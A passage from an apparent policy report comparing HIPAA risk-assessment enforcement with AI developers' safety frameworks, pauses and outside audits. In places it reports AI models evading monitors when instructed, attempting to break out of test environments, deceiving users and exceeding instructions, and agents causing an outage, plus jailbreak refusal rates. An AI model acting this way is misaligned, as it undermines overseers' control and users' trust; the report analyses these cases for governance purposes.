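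An AI company may have to act on a finding much sooner. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for alarms from the software that monitors its models. When the software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule is useful because it makes pausing the default, whereas in most organisations work continues while people argue about a finding, so delay favours whoever wants to do nothing.

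### OCR extends its enforcement to risk management

OCR's auditors graded risk management even lower than risk analysis in 2016 and 2017, but the agency's recent enforcement drive, the Risk Analysis Initiative, focused on the analysis. OCR now lists "an expansion to risk management" among four priorities for the year, in a statement quoted in *HHS OCR comments on its 2026 priorities*. Its director, Paula Stannard, confirmed the plan, according to The HIPAA Journal's *OCR Releases Video on HIPAA Security Rule Risk Management Requirements*.

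OCR released a video on risk management on 8 April 2026. *OCR Video Emphasizes Ongoing Risk Management Under the HIPAA Security Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mintz, reports that OCR drew on its recent investigations. According to the summary, OCR stressed that organisations have to adopt, maintain and document measures that actually reduce risk, and that risk management is not a one-time exercise or a paperwork obligation.

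This gives OCR a harder job, because it can judge a risk analysis largely by reading it, but to judge risk management it has to pick a finding and check what changed afterwards, such as a setting on a server or the result of a test. So far, the evidence mostly shows what OCR intends to do. Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026) examines four recent ransomware settlements, and in all four OCR alleged a failure to analyse risk properly. OCR may keep finding that failure first, because an organisation can't decide to ignore a risk it never identified.

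### The M.D. Anderson case

OCR had already tried to penalise a hospital that knew about a risk and was slow to deal with it. The University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center had had written encryption policies since 2006. When HHS announced its penalty in 2018, it said the hospital's own risk analyses had identified the lack of device encryption as a high risk. According to HHS, the hospital didn't begin to adopt encryption across the organisation until 2011, and still had unencrypted devices holding ePHI in January 2013.

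By then the hospital had started losing unencrypted devices, according to Mondaq. In 2012, somebody stole a faculty member's laptop, which held the ePHI of 29,021 people. Later that year, a trainee lost a USB drive with data on more than 2,000 people, and in 2013 a visiting researcher lost another with data on nearly 3,600. The hospital reported all three losses to HHS, which fined it $4,348,000.

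After the hospital went to court, HHS conceded that it could not defend a fine of more than $450,000, according to Justia's *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. United States* (2021). In January 2021, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down the whole penalty as arbitrary, capricious and contrary to law. Network for Public Health Law's *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. U.S. Department of Health* lists four grounds for the decision.

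The ground that matters most to anyone drafting a risk rule is the court's reading of the Security Rule's encryption provision, which directs organisations to "implement a mechanism to encrypt and decrypt" ePHI. HHS argued that the unencrypted devices showed that the hospital had not done so. According to the case-summary site Midpage, the hospital replied that it had policies, training and encrypted USB drives for its staff, and that a few employees' failure to use them didn't mean that no mechanism existed. The court agreed that the hospital had "a mechanism", and found that the provision did not require that mechanism to protect every device.

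The court had three other grounds for vacating the fine. HHS had also accused the hospital of disclosing patients' data, but it had no evidence that the data had reached anyone outside. HHS had not properly considered what it had done in similar cases, which the law firm Alston & Bird notes it now has to do. Bloomberg Law's *M.D. Anderson's $4.3 Million Fine for Patient Data Loss Vacated* (2021) reports that the fine was also far above a legal cap of $100,000 a year, so the hospital would have escaped most of it even if it had lost the argument about encryption.

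### Duties worded by means and by result

Under the court's reading, the hospital complied with the encryption rule even though its own risk analyses had called the lack of encryption a high risk, and that risk remained. The rule required a mechanism for encryption, which the hospital had, but didn't address whether the mechanism covered enough devices.

HIPAA's risk management duty requires measures "sufficient" to reduce the risk, but HHS relied on the encryption and disclosure rules instead. If it had used that duty, the hospital could not have won simply by showing that it had an encryption mechanism, and the hospital's own "high" risk ratings would have been strong evidence that the mechanism wasn't sufficient. HHS might still have lost, because a court could decide that a large hospital moving gradually towards full encryption was acting reasonably.

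Defining a duty by its result also has drawbacks, because a hospital can do nearly everything right and still lose a laptop. A rule that punished every loss would punish bad luck. The rule can avoid this by requiring a result that the hospital controls. For example, the hospital could be required to encrypt every portable device that holds patient data, check them all every three months, and fix any failures within a week. If one laptop turned out to be unencrypted, the hospital would fix it, but finding two hundred would show that the hospital had not been doing the checks.

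HHS has proposed changes to the Security Rule in this direction. According to Sidley, the draft is more specific about encryption, equipment inventories and several other technical controls, and would add a yearly compliance audit. At the start of June 2026, the government's agenda still listed the changes in the final rule stage, with a target date of May. More specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date sooner. That would be a bigger problem for AI safeguards than it is for encryption.

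A rule that only required AI developers to avoid a catastrophe would be useless, because a violation would become visible too late. A rule that required them to "operate a monitoring system" would have the same problem as the rule in M.D. Anderson, because a developer could comply by monitoring half its models. A better rule would require developers to monitor every run in which a model can use tools, and to show that the monitor catches at least 95% of the unsafe acts that testers stage. The 95% figure is only an example, and a regulator would need to revise it as models and monitors change, but an auditor could check whether a developer had met it.

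OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has both kinds of wording. It divides dangerous capabilities into High and Critical levels. If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets OpenAI resume once it has written those measures down, even if it has not met the standard. Elsewhere, the framework requires a result, because safeguards for a Critical model must "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, although OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

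### What OpenAI did when a model became Critical

OpenAI had to apply these clauses in August 2026. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. In April 2025, OpenAI had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one, but it seems not to have done so in time.

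On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

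OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating and concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

The framework seems to have constrained OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said it was slowing Astra's release because of the Critical threshold. OpenAI said the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. But the attack on Hugging Face had happened only weeks earlier, and OpenAI links the two-week pause to it, so some of the delay would probably have happened without the framework.

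OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, so it did not stop all development. It could argue that the duty to halt had ended because it had by then specified the controls a Critical model needed. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the 2025 framework set no Critical standard. OpenAI worked out the standard in the same few weeks it was deciding whether a valuable new model met it. The standard may have been strict, but nobody outside the company could have known beforehand what would fail it.

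On 18 August, OpenAI also said it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the test will be whether the new version makes the emergency safeguards permanent. A rewrite made after the first Critical model could be better informed than the original, but its requirements could also be set to match whatever OpenAI did in August.

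### The evidence that Astra's safeguards work

The framework has a good procedure for proving that a safeguard works. OpenAI is supposed to list the ways a severe harm could happen and match each one to a safeguard. It chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and sets an "efficacy threshold". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence, including an estimate of the remaining risk, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

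*Path to Astra* gives some of the measurements but not the thresholds. On tests in which people or software try to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, somebody who made ten attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

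1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%.

This shows why 91.5% is hard to interpret without a stated minimum for the whole system. It doesn't mean that most attackers would get what they want, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals.

In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol made the attempt in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI's post doesn't state how many runs there were, so readers can't work out how high Astra's true rate could be.

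OpenAI disclosed some of the remaining risk on release day. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to break safety restrictions, so the overall risk may have fallen. But monitoring was one of the main safeguards OpenAI had just strengthened. The overview doesn't name the person who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

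GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has the same Critical rating. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute concluded that its own results supported the rating for both models. The framework's requirements were the same as for GPT-6 Astra but easier to meet, because OpenAI had already built safeguards for a Critical model. Under the framework, it should reuse safeguards where it can.

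That is reasonable if the two models are similar. But the framework has no level above Critical, so a model far better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra would get the same rating and the same instructions. OpenAI would still have to judge whether the old safeguards were sufficient for it, but the threshold would no longer force anyone to stop.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's assessment changed a commercial decision most clearly in September. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it for safety reasons. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

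She didn't say which written threshold it had missed. The 2025 framework has no numerical limit on deception and mentions it mainly as something OpenAI might have to rule out when arguing that a model's safeguards are adequate. The bar may have come from newer internal requirements that OpenAI had by September, including an alignment test that a model must pass before employees can use it.

There is no sign that OpenAI changed the document to fit the decision, but it isn't clear that a public document constrained the decision either. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, California would have had trouble pointing to a sentence in the framework that the release had violated. This was also a fairly easy case, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so OpenAI had some commercial reason not to release it. A model that customers love but that could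 help someone attack a power grid would be a harder test.

California may struggle to enforce even a written commitment. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports a watchdog group's allegation that OpenAI broke its own safety commitments, and therefore state law, when it released a coding model in February. OpenAI disputes this, and the disagreement is partly about ambiguous wording. OpenAI's framework requires protection against misaligned behaviour when the company uses a model rated High for cybersecurity internally at large scale. But the neighbouring column describes some of the danger as arising "in conjunction with" an ability to work alone for long periods. A reader could conclude that a model without that ability doesn't need the protection.

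OpenAI also has more than one framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses its legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework remains its own approach to the most serious risks and may go beyond what the law requires. The promise to halt development is in the Preparedness Framework. A law that holds a developer to its framework should explicitly cover every published safety commitment, or the developer could keep its strictest promises in a document that nobody can enforce.

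### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place for a more capable model, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it removed its unilateral commitments to pause from the policy. Its main argument was that stopping alone would do little good if less careful companies carried on.

This argument has some merit. If one of five similar companies stops, the public still faces the danger from the other four and loses whatever safety research the fifth would have done on its newest models. OpenAI's framework also allows for a competitor's recklessness, but OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change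 publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor.

A unilateral promise matters most when competitors carry on, which is a problem for Anthropic's argument. If everyone stopped together, no company would lose its position by stopping, and the promise would require little sacrifice. The critics include the organisers of a November 2026 statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They cited the February decision, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026).

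The change removed a constraint before it could force a pause. That is better than quietly breaking the promise, since outsiders could see the change and object. But the change also leaves more to Anthropic's judgment when a decision comes up. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic believed it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The report may be right, but a company that argues each case separately can always find reasons to continue.

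SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes and justifies the change. A legislature could let developers revise their thresholds but delay when a looser threshold takes effect. If the old threshold still applied to every model already in training, a developer could correct a bad threshold but couldn't loosen it to pass a model that was about to fail. The law would need an exception for real errors, which a regulator would have to approve.

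### When to assess again

HIPAA sets no fixed interval for repeating a risk analysis. The Security Rule requires organisations to review their security measures as needed, and to evaluate them periodically and when the organisation's operations or environment change. HHS's guidance says that some organisations may repeat the analysis every year and others every three years, depending on their circumstances. It also says that events such as a security incident, new technology or a change of ownership call for an update.

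This flexibility suits a small clinic whose systems rarely change, but it also makes neglect easy. The auditors found one organisation that had never updated its 2013 plan. An organisation could also copy its old analysis each year and change the date. A regulator can catch this by comparing several years' versions. If the same high risk appears in each one with a later deadline, the organisation is repeating the assessment without acting on it. M.D. Anderson began encrypting devices across the organisation five years after adopting its encryption policies.

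For AI, a yearly review is much too slow. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, planned GPT-6.1 for October and released GPT-6.2 in November. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI is to consider every six months whether to update its reports, and to revise them after further training or riskier integrations, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The six-month check is a useful backstop, but events have to trigger most reassessments. The table compares some important events with the triggers in the Preparedness Framework.

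| Event | Why the old assessment may no longer hold | What OpenAI's 2025 framework covers |
|---|---|---|
| New or further training | The model may gain abilities or lose safe habits | Every frontier model planned for release, and smaller updates with an unexpectedly large gain in capability |
| New tools or features | The same model can do more with what it knows | Changes big enough that the existing reports no longer reasonably apply |
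| Wider permissions or longer unattended work | A mistake can spread further before anyone notices | Not named, though it could count as a significant change in how OpenAI deploys the model |
| New internal use | Employees may use the model with fewer safeguards | Agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability |
| An incident or near miss | It may show that an estimate was wrong | A review of the safeguards if reasonable evidence shows that they aren't working |

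A change in permissions is easy to overlook because the model itself stays the same. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to its system card about "dots", always-on agents that use the model. An always-on agent can make mistakes when no one is prompting it, unlike a chatbot that only responds to questions. A rule that required a new assessment only for a new model would not have covered this change.

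The trigger for smaller updates has a different problem. A developer can't know whether an update has brought an unexpectedly large gain without testing it. OpenAI's framework partly solves this with two kinds of test. Automated tests are cheap enough to run on every model the framework covers, and slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and work by outside experts, are for cases that need more evidence. A company that releases a model every few weeks could run the automated tests on every update and do a full assessment when the results jump.

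Small gains add up, so a rule for repeating a full assessment should use the last fully assessed model as the baseline. Suppose a developer promises a full assessment whenever a model's score on a hacking test rises by at least 10 percentage points. The last fully assessed model scored 20%, and each update since has added 4 points. If the developer compares each update with the one before, none will trigger a full assessment. If it compares them with the last fully assessed model, the third update will trigger one, because it scores 32%.

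An incident should trigger stricter requirements than a new release does, because it is evidence that the existing assessment was wrong. The law could require the developer to stop the activity involved until the person who accepted the original risk has read the findings and signed again. This would have been useful in July, when OpenAI restarted its tests after the outage its agents had caused.

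Some assessments also need to happen before a model is finished, because a developer close to a release deadline has already paid for the training and has much more to lose by stopping. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Even a short document would help if it stated which test results would stop the run and who had the authority to restart it.

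## Checking the assessment from outside

Even if a safety document states which test result would stop a training run and who may restart it, the people running the training can ignore it. Someone outside the organisation has to check whether they do. The possible checks vary widely in cost, and the cheapest is the easiest to cheat.

### Four ways to check one claim

Suppose a hospital group's risk analysis claims that it has encrypted all 400 of its laptops.

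A reviewer can start by reading the file to see whether the claim is dated and signed, and whether it contradicts last year's analysis or the IT budget. This takes little effort and catches careless organisations, but it won't catch a false claim that is consistent with everything else in the file.

Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down. The IT lead may explain that "all 400" means only the laptops the group bought centrally, not the ones departments bought themselves. A nurse may know about an old laptop everyone on the ward shares. Staff are more careful about what they say when their manager is in the room, so the reviewer should talk to them alone.

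Tracing means following a finding through the organisation's records to the safeguard meant to address it. For the laptops, the reviewer would look for the decision to encrypt them, the purchase, the installation log and the latest check. The lawyer Adam Greene said OCR expects a risk management plan to match the risk analysis "one to one" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2018). He added that an organisation should keep evidence of carrying out the plan, such as proof that it encrypted every desktop by the date it set. Tracing shows where the work stopped, but the organisation wrote most of the records itself.

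Finally, the reviewer can test the safeguard by checking the settings on a random sample of laptops. If 40 of the 400 have no encryption and she checks 30, she has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 40. She has to choose the laptops herself, without notice, or the group could fix those 30 beforehand. Even a perfect result covers only one safeguard on one day, and it wouldn't show that the group had overlooked its photocopiers.

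A sensible reviewer with a week would read the whole file, use it to decide whom to interview, trace a sample of findings, and test the few safeguards that matter most.

### The inspector general's report on OCR

OCR's desk audits relied almost entirely on reading documents. In November 2024, the HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog, published its review of the audit programme from 2016 to 2020. The review covered 30 of the 207 final audit reports, all on hospitals and health systems.

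OCR's audit protocol lists 180 requirements. The desk audits covered eight, and no organisation faced all eight. Only two, risk analysis and risk management, came from the Security Rule. Both are administrative safeguards, which concern how an organisation plans and manages its security. The auditors checked no physical safeguards, such as server-room locks, or technical ones, such as login controls. The inspector general concluded that the auditors had most likely missed hospitals that lacked these basic defences.

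OCR chose those two requirements because organisations had struggled with them in 2012. This was a reasonable place to start, since a hospital that has never analysed its risks probably has other problems too. But the audits couldn't show whether a hospital with a good analysis was also secure.

The follow-up was weak as well. OCR identified serious compliance issues at more than 70 of the organisations it audited, but it opened compliance reviews of only three, and only one of these concerned the Security Rule. It had no written policy on when to open a review. It didn't require organisations to fix the problems its auditors found, or check whether they had. It did no more audits after 2017 in the period under review, and hadn't resumed them by June 2024.

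OCR blamed a lack of money and staff. Between the 2010 and 2023 fiscal years, annual complaints to OCR, including those about civil rights, rose from 11,426 to 46,401. Reports of large data breaches rose from 2 to 721, while the number of investigators fell from 130 to 91, fewer than two per state. Healthcare Dive reports that OCR's budget had held steady at around $38 million. OCR had also cited a lack of money years before, saying in Health Data Management's *HHS Inspector General*, an article on an earlier review, that it had received no funds for a permanent audit programme.

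Lack of money explains why OCR audited so few organisations and requirements. It is a weaker excuse for having no written policy on serious failures, because a policy costs little to write.

OCR accepted three of the inspector general's four recommendations but refused to set standards for ensuring that organisations correct deficiencies on time. It argued that it can't force an organisation to fix deficiencies, because the organisation can choose to pay a penalty instead of agreeing to a corrective action plan. It had asked Congress for the power to seek court orders. OCR also said the audits were voluntary and meant to help, and worried that fewer organisations would take part if an audit could lead to punishment.

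The inspector general replied that paying a penalty doesn't release anyone from the rule, and that OCR could at least warn organisations that uncorrected problems may lead to a compliance review. OCR is probably right to worry about participation, but that is also a reason not to rely on volunteers, because the organisations with the most to hide are the most likely to decline an audit.

In July 2026, the HHS Office of Inspector General closed the three accepted recommendations as implemented, including the one to cover physical and technical safeguards. It closed the disputed one as unimplemented.

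The status of OCR's newest audits is less clear. On its web page *OCR's HIPAA Audit Program*, last reviewed on 31 December 2024, the HHS Office for Civil Rights says it has initiated its 2024–2025 audits of 50 organisations. But in its *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule*, it said it had initiated no audits in 2024 because it lacked the money. Perhaps OCR announced the audits at the very end of 2024 and sent out its first requests in 2025. It promised an industry report when the audits finish, but doesn't appear to have published one yet.

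OCR is also using a 41-question survey of the organisations it audited in 2016 and 2017 to find out what the audits achieved. It has promised not to use the answers for enforcement, which should encourage honesty. But the survey went out at least seven years after the audits, and it relies on the organisations' own reports of whether they improved.

### When the outsider misses the problem

Many organisations hire outside firms to analyse their risks, but auditors from the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) found that these firms often fail to meet the rule too. OCR's *Report on 2016-2017 HIPAA Audits* gives no numbers for this, but makes clear that the organisation remains responsible for its risk analysis, whoever writes it.

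An organisation can hire several outside assessors and still have no proper risk analysis. St. Joseph Health bought a server with a file-sharing program whose default setting let anyone on the internet open the files, potentially exposing the data of nearly 32,000 patients. It had hired contractors to assess its risks, but federal investigators called the result a "patchwork" that fell short of an analysis of the whole organisation, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *2016 HIPAA cases offer insights into HIPAA audits* (2017). Each contractor may have done exactly what St. Joseph asked, but a reviewer who accepts a narrow scope can do good work and still miss a problem like the one on the server.

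In a much worse case, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), an official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but had given the ministry the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, signed off the work without checking it properly.

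Haddon-Cave found that people at all three organisations assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. He concluded that a careful safety case would have caught the danger and prevented the loss. QinetiQ could have noticed that something was wrong without special expertise, just by counting the hazards that BAE had not closed.

An outside audit also has to take place, and New York City has had trouble ensuring that it does. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent auditor test it for bias and must post a summary of the results. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that student investigators looked for these summaries at 391 employers and found 18.

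The other 373 employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. It applies only if the software largely replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no summary can't tell an employer that ignored the law from one it didn't cover.

In an audit published in December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints, which is a poor way to enforce this rule because rejected applicants rarely know that software played a part.

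Frontier AI laws should have less trouble with coverage. So few companies count as large frontier developers that a regulator can list them and notice when an audit report is missing. But an AI law could easily repeat another weakness of Local Law 144. An employer whose audit finds bias has to publish the figures, but the law doesn't require the employer to change the tool or stop using it.

### Tracing twenty risks to the end

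A reviewer can learn a lot from a risk list without being an expert on the risks. Suppose an organisation's assessment lists 20 of them. Fourteen have an owner, a named person responsible for dealing with the risk. Nine of those also have a deadline, and five of the nine have proof that the safeguard is running. The reviewer can therefore trace

5 ÷ 20 = 25%

of the risks all the way from the finding to a working safeguard. The table shows where the others stop and what she should ask next.

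| How far the records go | Risks | What the reviewer asks next |
|---|---|---|
| No owner | 6 | Did someone with authority accept this risk, or did everyone forget it? |
| Owner, but no deadline | 5 | Does the owner know about the job, and who has approved the money? |
| Owner and deadline, but no proof | 4 | Has the deadline passed, and how often has it moved? |
| Owner, deadline and proof | 5 | Can the reviewer watch the safeguard work today? |

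The 25% is a starting point, and the answers could make it look better or worse. Suppose someone with the right authority had knowingly accepted three of the six risks that have no owner, and had written down why. Those three need no new safeguard, so the reviewer could leave them out, which would give 5 out of 17, or 29%. But suppose eight of the 20 risks are high and only one of those is among the five with proof. The organisation would then have dealt with 12.5% of its serious risks and spent most of its effort on easier ones.

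The figure is also less certain if the 20 risks are a sample. If the reviewer drew them at random from a list of 400, the share for the whole list could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. Even at 49%, the organisation would not have finished most of the work.

She should then trace in the other direction, because starting from the assessment's list won't reveal risks that the list omits. She could pick the latest security incident, the newest system and the largest contractor's invoice, and look for each one in the assessment. At OpenAI in July, a reviewer could have started from the outage that the company's agents had caused and asked to see how the company had changed its assessment of the test environment before restarting the tests.

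An AI developer's proof should be recent and specific. A purchase record or a diagram proves little about a monitor that watches a model for unsafe acts. A log from last week would be much better if it recorded staff staging 50 unsafe acts and the monitor catching 48. The reviewer could then stage ten more herself.

### Who would audit an AI developer

The White House accord is only two pages long, according to Mascellino, and explains little about the outside auditor it calls for. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then audit them. It could also agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers might mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

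Avani Desai runs Schellman, an assessment firm that sells the kind of accredited review she recommends. Stricter standards would probably bring her firm business and might keep out competitors. Readers can easily check her description of the gap against such a short document, but they should be more sceptical of her remedy, which includes minimum qualifications for assessors and, in some cases, accreditation.

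The table compares the accord with other arrangements for checking a developer from outside.

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Who chooses them | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, not defined further | The developer | Apparently whatever the developer agrees to |
| Illinois, from 2028 | An independent auditor | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary, without redactions |
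| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators with relevant expertise | The developer | The model, and what they need to test it |
| European Commission's own powers | The Commission, or independent experts it appoints | The Commission | The model, and source code if needed |
| US voluntary testing | The federal government | The government, if the developer takes part | The model before release |

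California and New York aren't in the table because they leave outside assessment to the developer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), still a discussion draft, proposes federally licensed auditors in a subtitle on "Independent Verification". Licensing would at least settle who is allowed to do the assessments.

Under the accord, the Illinois rules and the EU Code, the developer hires its own checker. The deadlines Stan reports give the government's AI task force no say in the choice. An auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to please the developer. Most audits involve judgments that could reasonably go either way, so the auditor can settle each one in the developer's favour without being dishonest.

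An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are hired, paid and checked matters a lot. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that had to hire their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The researchers made these changes together, so we can't tell which one had the most effect. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than judging a safety framework. But an AI law could copy all of these changes. Developers could pay into a fund, and a regulator could choose the auditor. New York is already set to charge developers for the cost of its new office.

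Access limits what even an honest auditor can find. To use all four ways of checking, an auditor would need the unredacted assessment, private conversations with staff, the company's logs, and the model itself, including the version with its safeguards off. Illinois promises all the "materials" that are reasonably necessary, which clearly includes documents, but it is less clear whether it includes several days of experiments on an unreleased model. If it doesn't, a developer could hand over all its documents without letting the auditor test what they say.

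Timing is another difficulty. Desai welcomes a new service from the company AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. It combines an established type of audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. That is frequent for an audit, but at OpenAI's recent pace of releases, a quarterly test could come too late for a model or miss it altogether.

### What government testing adds

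Government testers don't depend on the developer for their next contract. They can also use secret information, such as how foreign hackers work, that a private auditor would rarely have. They test the model directly, so they don't have to trust the developer's account. For example, when the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, its results gave outsiders a second source for OpenAI's "Critical" rating.

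In the United States, this testing is voluntary. According to EY, an accounting firm that sells audits, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, announced agreements on 5 May 2026 that give it access to several developers' models before release. In June, President Trump signed an order that creates a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before they go public. Newsday (2026) reports that the vetting concerns national security risks and that developers can decline to take part.

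The government has kept the details of that framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups urged the president on 9 September to publish it. The government has good reason to keep some results secret, since a report on how a model helps to make a weapon could itself be dangerous, but that doesn't justify hiding the procedure. If outsiders don't know which risks the government tests for, or what happens when a model does badly, a developer could cite the government's review to reassure customers who don't know what it covered.

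Testing a model also reveals little about the company. Government testers might find that a model can break into a well-defended network, but they wouldn't learn whether the developer's staff already knew this and left it out of the assessment. They usually see a model near its release, so they may miss the risks of training it and of using it inside the company. An auditor who traces findings and a government institute that tests models would therefore catch different failures.

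Both kinds of work need people. A policy paper on artificialintelligenceact.eu supports expanding the safety unit of the EU's AI Office to 100 staff and argues that the office will need many more exceptionally qualified people. The Commission has strong powers to test models, but OCR's record shows that a power to audit achieves little without the staff to use it.

### The case against compulsory audits

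Opponents of compulsory audits can point out that few people are qualified to do them. Many of those who understand frontier models work for the developers, used to work for them, or hope to. If a law required audits now, developers might have to choose between an accounting firm that doesn't understand the models and a small testing group that depends on their goodwill for access.

Dividing the work would solve part of the problem. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, that assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and that neither group is qualified to assess everything. An accountant could do most of the tracing exercise above. Only the last step, testing the safeguard, needs an expert. Illinois has also given the profession until 2028 to prepare, but setting a deadline won't by itself produce more experts.

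Secrecy is a more awkward problem, because every auditor who learns how a company protects its model weights is another person a spy could bribe or hack. Illinois reduces this risk by letting developers keep documents on their own premises. Auditors rarely need a copy of the weights either, because they can run tests on the developer's computers while its staff watch. This protects the secrets but also shows the developer what the auditors are looking for, so they should not reveal which tests they have chosen until just before running them.

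The cost of an audit is easier to defend for large developers than for small ones. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, it would take at most 1% of the revenue of a company above the $500 million threshold, but it could ruin a start-up. Desai herself warns against standards that small companies can't afford. For a leading developer, delaying a release by a month could cost far more than the auditor's fee. A law could avoid some of that delay by having auditors check the company's procedures throughout the year, leaving only the tests of a new model for the weeks before its release.

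False assurance is the most serious objection, because an audit could leave people less safe than no audit would. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, and his company's approval gave the ministry a reason to stop asking questions. A board that receives a clean audit report may also stop asking, and so may a regulator with a small staff. The danger is greatest when a report gives only a verdict. "The developer has substantially complied" could describe a company that has dealt with every serious risk or one that has kept many easy promises.

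A law can make that harder by specifying what the report must contain. It could require the auditor to state which models and test environments she examined, which she asked to see but couldn't, how many risks she traced to a working safeguard, and which safeguards she tested herself. A reader would not be very reassured to learn that she had traced 5 of 20 risks and tested none of the safeguards.

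The regulator should also repeat part of the auditor's work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. OCR has fewer than 100 investigators, far too few to do this for the vast number of clinics in the health sector. But only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, so a team of 20 competent people could take a few findings from every developer's audit each year and check whether the safeguard described in each one works.

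## Penalties, settlements and the incentive to write less

An audit can expose an empty risk assessment, but the organisation has little reason to replace it unless keeping it costs money. OCR has made organisations pay since 2008, mostly through settlements. The payments are usually small, and organisations may care more about the lawsuits that follow a breach. The American state AI laws also give developers a reason to write less, because they mainly penalise a developer for breaking its own promises.

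### From a breach to a settlement

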